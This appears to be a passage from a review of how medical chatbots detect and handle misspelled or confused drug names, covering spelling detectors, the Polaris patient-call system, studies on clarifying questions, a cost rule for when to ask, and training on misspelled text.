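The dictionary check's F1 is almost as high as the others' because it flags nearly everything, and 40% of these names were misspelled. A far smaller share of the names a chatbot receives would be misspelled. On the full set of 3,586 nursing-home names, BERTDrug caught 72% of the misspellings and flagged about 15% of the correct names. If 2% of the drug names that users type are misspelled, it would flag about 14 misspelled names and 143 correct ones out of every 1,000. The error rate for drug names is probably higher than 2%, but even at 10%, about two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

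All the detectors misjudged the same 100 names. Of these, 99 were correct spellings that the detectors took for errors, mostly brand names such as Veozah, a drug for hot flushes. Generic names often share endings that a model can learn, but a brand name like Xeljanz looks like a typing error.

Lu and colleagues also compared their models with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. On 2,000 RxNorm names and misspellings, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.72, against 0.86 for BERTDrug. On 200 nursing-home names, GPT-4o did best on most measures, although the specialized models had higher precision and raised fewer false alarms. Training on random typos may have prepared the specialized models poorly for real errors, which include spelling by ear and splitting a name in the wrong place. GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training text could have included some of the names.

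None of these detectors would catch "hydralazine" (for blood pressure) typed instead of "hydroxyzine" (for itching), because they receive only the drug name and were trained to treat every correctly spelled name as correct. Catching the mistake requires information about the person, such as why they take the drug or what their doctor prescribed.

### A detector with access to the patient's record

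In *Polaris*, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) describe a system of the same name that the company Hippocratic AI built for phone calls with patients. A main language model talks to the patient while several specialized models monitor the conversation. One of these picks out drug names in every turn. Its training data included common misspellings and mispronunciations, since speech recognition software can garble a name that the patient pronounced correctly. Another model compares the dose the patient reports with the dose in their record.

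If a drug name is unclear, Polaris asks the patient to clarify it. If the drug is in neither the patient's record nor a physician-approved reference table, Polaris advises the patient to consult a healthcare professional. This step could catch some mix-ups that a spelling check would miss, such as a patient with a prescription for hydroxyzine saying "hydralazine", which is a valid drug name but doesn't match the record. Polaris might not identify the intended drug, but it would at least avoid explaining how to take the wrong one.

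To test this, nurses played patients who mispronounced drug names or referred to drugs in ambiguous or inaccurate ways. Other nurses then judged whether the system eventually identified the right drug. Polaris succeeded in 96% of cases, GPT-4 in 91% and Llama 2 70B in 68%. Polaris's developers reported these results themselves in 2024, and the models they compared it with are now old. They gave no score for human nurses on this task, and they didn't separate results for garbled names from results for names of other real drugs. The 96% therefore doesn't show how well Polaris handles a switch from hydroxyzine to hydralazine.

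### How often chatbots ask

Most chatbots have no patient record to check, so they have to ask the user. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 575 ambiguous general-knowledge questions, such as "Who is Ben Stone?" (several fictional characters share the name). Most models identified the majority of these questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. But when the models had to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

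The models asked even less often when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages. A health assistant that searches vetted pages may have the same problem when a misspelling such as "ilium" brings up good pages about the wrong subject.

Su and Cardie's models date from 2025 or earlier. Some newer models ask more often, but they vary widely. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases in which experts had decided that the model needed more information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked for it in over half of these cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%.

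An unfamiliar drug name doesn't reliably prompt a model to ask the user about it either, perhaps because a familiar ending makes the name look real. Mo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 rarely expressed uncertainty about the fake drugs it accepted. They counted suggesting a misspelling or asking for clarification as expressing uncertainty, so the model rarely did either.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested three models on four written cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model's first reply gave advice on managing at home before the patient had answered any questions. With an instruction to ask first, no model gave such advice in its first reply.

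Models also ask for more information when none is available. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, showed three recent models the same 200 descriptions of patients, most of them incomplete. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician. The three models did not all make the same choice in 137 cases. One model, Qwen, asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had all the available information. A developer who lets the model decide when to ask will therefore get very different behaviour from different models.

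### Whether asking improves the answer

The strongest evidence that asking helps comes from tests in which the question leaves out facts about the patient. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) hid about half of the symptoms in each of 1,034 artificial patient records. Five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to name the diagnosis. In one condition, a separate program first asked follow-up questions, and a simulated patient answered them from the full record.

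| What the models did | Right broad category | Exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly or rephrased the question first | 75% to 84% | 0.6% to 11.0% |
| Answered after the follow-up questions | 89% to 91% | 57.7% to 71.1% |

Rephrasing the question didn't help because it added no information. Likewise, rewriting a question about "hydralazine" doesn't add the missing fact that the person takes the drug for itching. Follow-up questions helped identify the exact diagnosis much more than the broad category. Many confusable drugs pose a similar problem, because the system has to choose between two close candidates.

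The improvement would probably be smaller with real patients, who can forget, misunderstand or give up. The test also made it unusually hard to answer without asking. Without follow-up questions, every model was right far less often than the 29% it would have scored by always guessing viral sinusitis, the most common diagnosis. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports a smaller gap on one set of medical cases, where accuracy was 0.69 with limited information and 0.91 with full information.

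Asking a question can also make a model more likely to answer without making it more accurate. In 105 cases, Yang and Wu compared giving Qwen a fact it had requested with giving it a randomly chosen one. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after the requested fact and 57.1% after the random one, but its diagnoses were not reliably more accurate. A misspelling is simpler to clarify because usually the only question is which of two words the person meant, but none of these studies tested misspellings.

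### What asking costs the user

Google researchers studied how people react to clarifying questions in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots. The standard Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a clarifying question in 8.0% of its first replies, while a version trained to ask for details did so in 87.7%.

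Conversations with the second chatbot lasted 4.51 turns on average, compared with 3.69 for the first. All of the increase came from people trying to find the cause of their symptoms. Participants rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful and more relevant. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference for which was easier to use or which they would choose next time. The study didn't check whether the answers were more accurate.

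Users can also miss a chatbot's questions. In an earlier round of interviews, a chatbot placed its questions within or after long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues later moved the answer to a separate column, which left the questions on their own in the main conversation. The two chatbots in the larger study differed in both layout and training, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

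### Reading the name back

A system can also ask the user to confirm a suggested interpretation, for example "Do you mean hydroxyzine, for itching?" This is easier to answer than a request to spell the name again, which might produce the same misspelling. The drug's purpose is the most useful part of the question, because many people know what they take a medicine for even if they can't spell its name.

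Users who are asked to confirm a doubtful name may accept a wrong one. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app that reads handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh and asks the user to confirm doubtful names. The app made 28 suggestions, and its tester, who was also the study's author, rejected 18. But the tester accepted "Relaxo (dantrolene)", a muscle relaxant, when the prescription was for Rolac, a painkiller. The app then warned of a drug interaction that didn't exist. A patient who knows less about medicines might make this mistake more often.

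Asking "Is this hydroxyzine, for itching, or hydralazine, for blood pressure?" steers the user less than suggesting only one of the drugs. The system should also accept "neither", since people confuse hydroxyzine with several other drugs. If the user doesn't know, the safest reply is to ask them to read the name from the label or call a pharmacist.

### A rule for when to ask

A system should ask when the expected harm from misreading the question is greater than the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the system's preferred reading is wrong, H the harm if it answers on that basis, and C the cost of a question to the user. The system should ask if

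p × H > C

This rule is slightly stricter than the earlier one for labelling test questions because it penalises every question put to the user, not only needless ones. Even a useful question takes the user an extra turn. If a harmful answer is 10 times as bad as a question, the threshold for p rises from about 9% to 10%.

The table applies the rule to the invented odds used earlier for spelling correction, with C set to 1 and H to 10:

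| Question as typed | Odds for the preferred reading | p | p × H | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often can I take hydroxazine? | Hydroxyzine, 100 to 1 | 1% | 0.1 | Answer |
| Will hydroxazine affect my blood pressure? | Hydroxyzine, 2 to 1 | 33% | 3.3 | Ask |
| Can I take hydralazine for itching? | Hydralazine, 20 to 1 | 5% | 0.5 | Answer |

For the second question, the expected harm of answering without asking the user is 3.3 times the burden of asking. Asking would be worthwhile even if a harmful answer were only four times as bad as having to ask.

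When the system answers under this rule, its reply can still name the drug and its purpose. A good answer to the third question would be that hydralazine treats high blood pressure and that hydroxyzine, which has a similar name, treats itching.

The rule assumes that the user will notice the question and answer it correctly. If a share r of users do, asking prevents that share of the harm, and the system should ask if p × H × r > C. In the blood pressure example, r has to be above 30%. If only 1 in 10 users answered, as in the interviews by Sayres and colleagues, the benefit would be 0.33, which is less than C. Making the question easier to notice would be better than not asking it.

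The hardest number to estimate is p. A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide, so developers would need to collect questions whose intended meaning they know. They could then check whether the system is wrong about one time in three when it estimates p as 33%. Clinicians would also have to set H, which varies between drugs.

### Training on misspelled text

Training on misspelled text avoids the need to ask the user. Developers add misspelled copies of the training examples but keep the original answers, so the model learns to answer both versions the same way.

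Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, tried this with BERT, the older language model on which BERTDrug is based. They misspelled the medical terms in research abstracts by swapping two letters or hitting a neighbouring key, which turned "warfarin" into "warafrin" or "warfsrin". Then they tested how well the model found the names of diseases and chemicals.

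Before the extra training, neighbouring-key errors lowered the F1 for disease names from 0.828 to 0.360. The training raised the F1 on misspelled text to 0.704 without lowering the score on clean text, which was 0.835 afterwards. But in one of the two versions of BERT tested, training on swapped letters lowered the F1 for misspelled chemical names from 0.728 to 0.638.

Training on swapped letters also made the model worse at a second task, judging how similar two biomedical sentences are. On clean text, the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.832 to 0.615. This result contradicts Araujo and colleagues' conclusion that the training had no significant effect on clean text. The drop could mean that training a model to overlook small differences in spelling makes it worse at judging differences in meaning, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

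Developers of neural search tools can also train a model on typos, so that it learns to treat "hydroxazine" and "hydroxyzine" as the same word. The training moves the numerical representation of the misspelling closer to those of passages about the drug. Lu and colleagues took their five kinds of typo from a 2021 paper by Zhuang and Zuccon on handling typos in BERT-based search, but they used them to train a detector, which has to learn to tell the two spellings apart.

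According to Sperduti and Moreo, researchers have developed few new methods of handling misspellings since large language models appeared, probably because experiments on such models are expensive. *Perceive and Calibrate* avoids retraining because of this expense. In its tests, typos in questions about medical scans lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-5-Mini and by 16.4 points for a small open model. Its method has several copies of the same model correct the question and then combine their corrections, using the scan as a further clue. The stated aim is for the model to give about the same answer to the altered question as to the original.

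That aim is right for "hydroxazine" but wrong for "hydralazine". A model can tell the two apart only if it has learned that "hydralazine" is a word with its own meaning. It has probably learned this for common terms, but is more likely to treat the name of a rare or new drug as a misspelling of a familiar one.

Developers could reduce this risk by discarding any generated typo that spells another medical term. They could also add confusable pairs to the training data as examples that need different answers, so that the model learns to treat "hydroxazine" as a misspelling of hydroxyzine but hydralazine as a different drug.

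A test of such a model would need to measure both how often it answers a garbled question correctly and how often it changes its answer when the question names a different drug. Araujo and colleagues measured only tolerance of garbled words, so a model that treated hydralazine and hydroxyzine as the same drug could still do well on their test.
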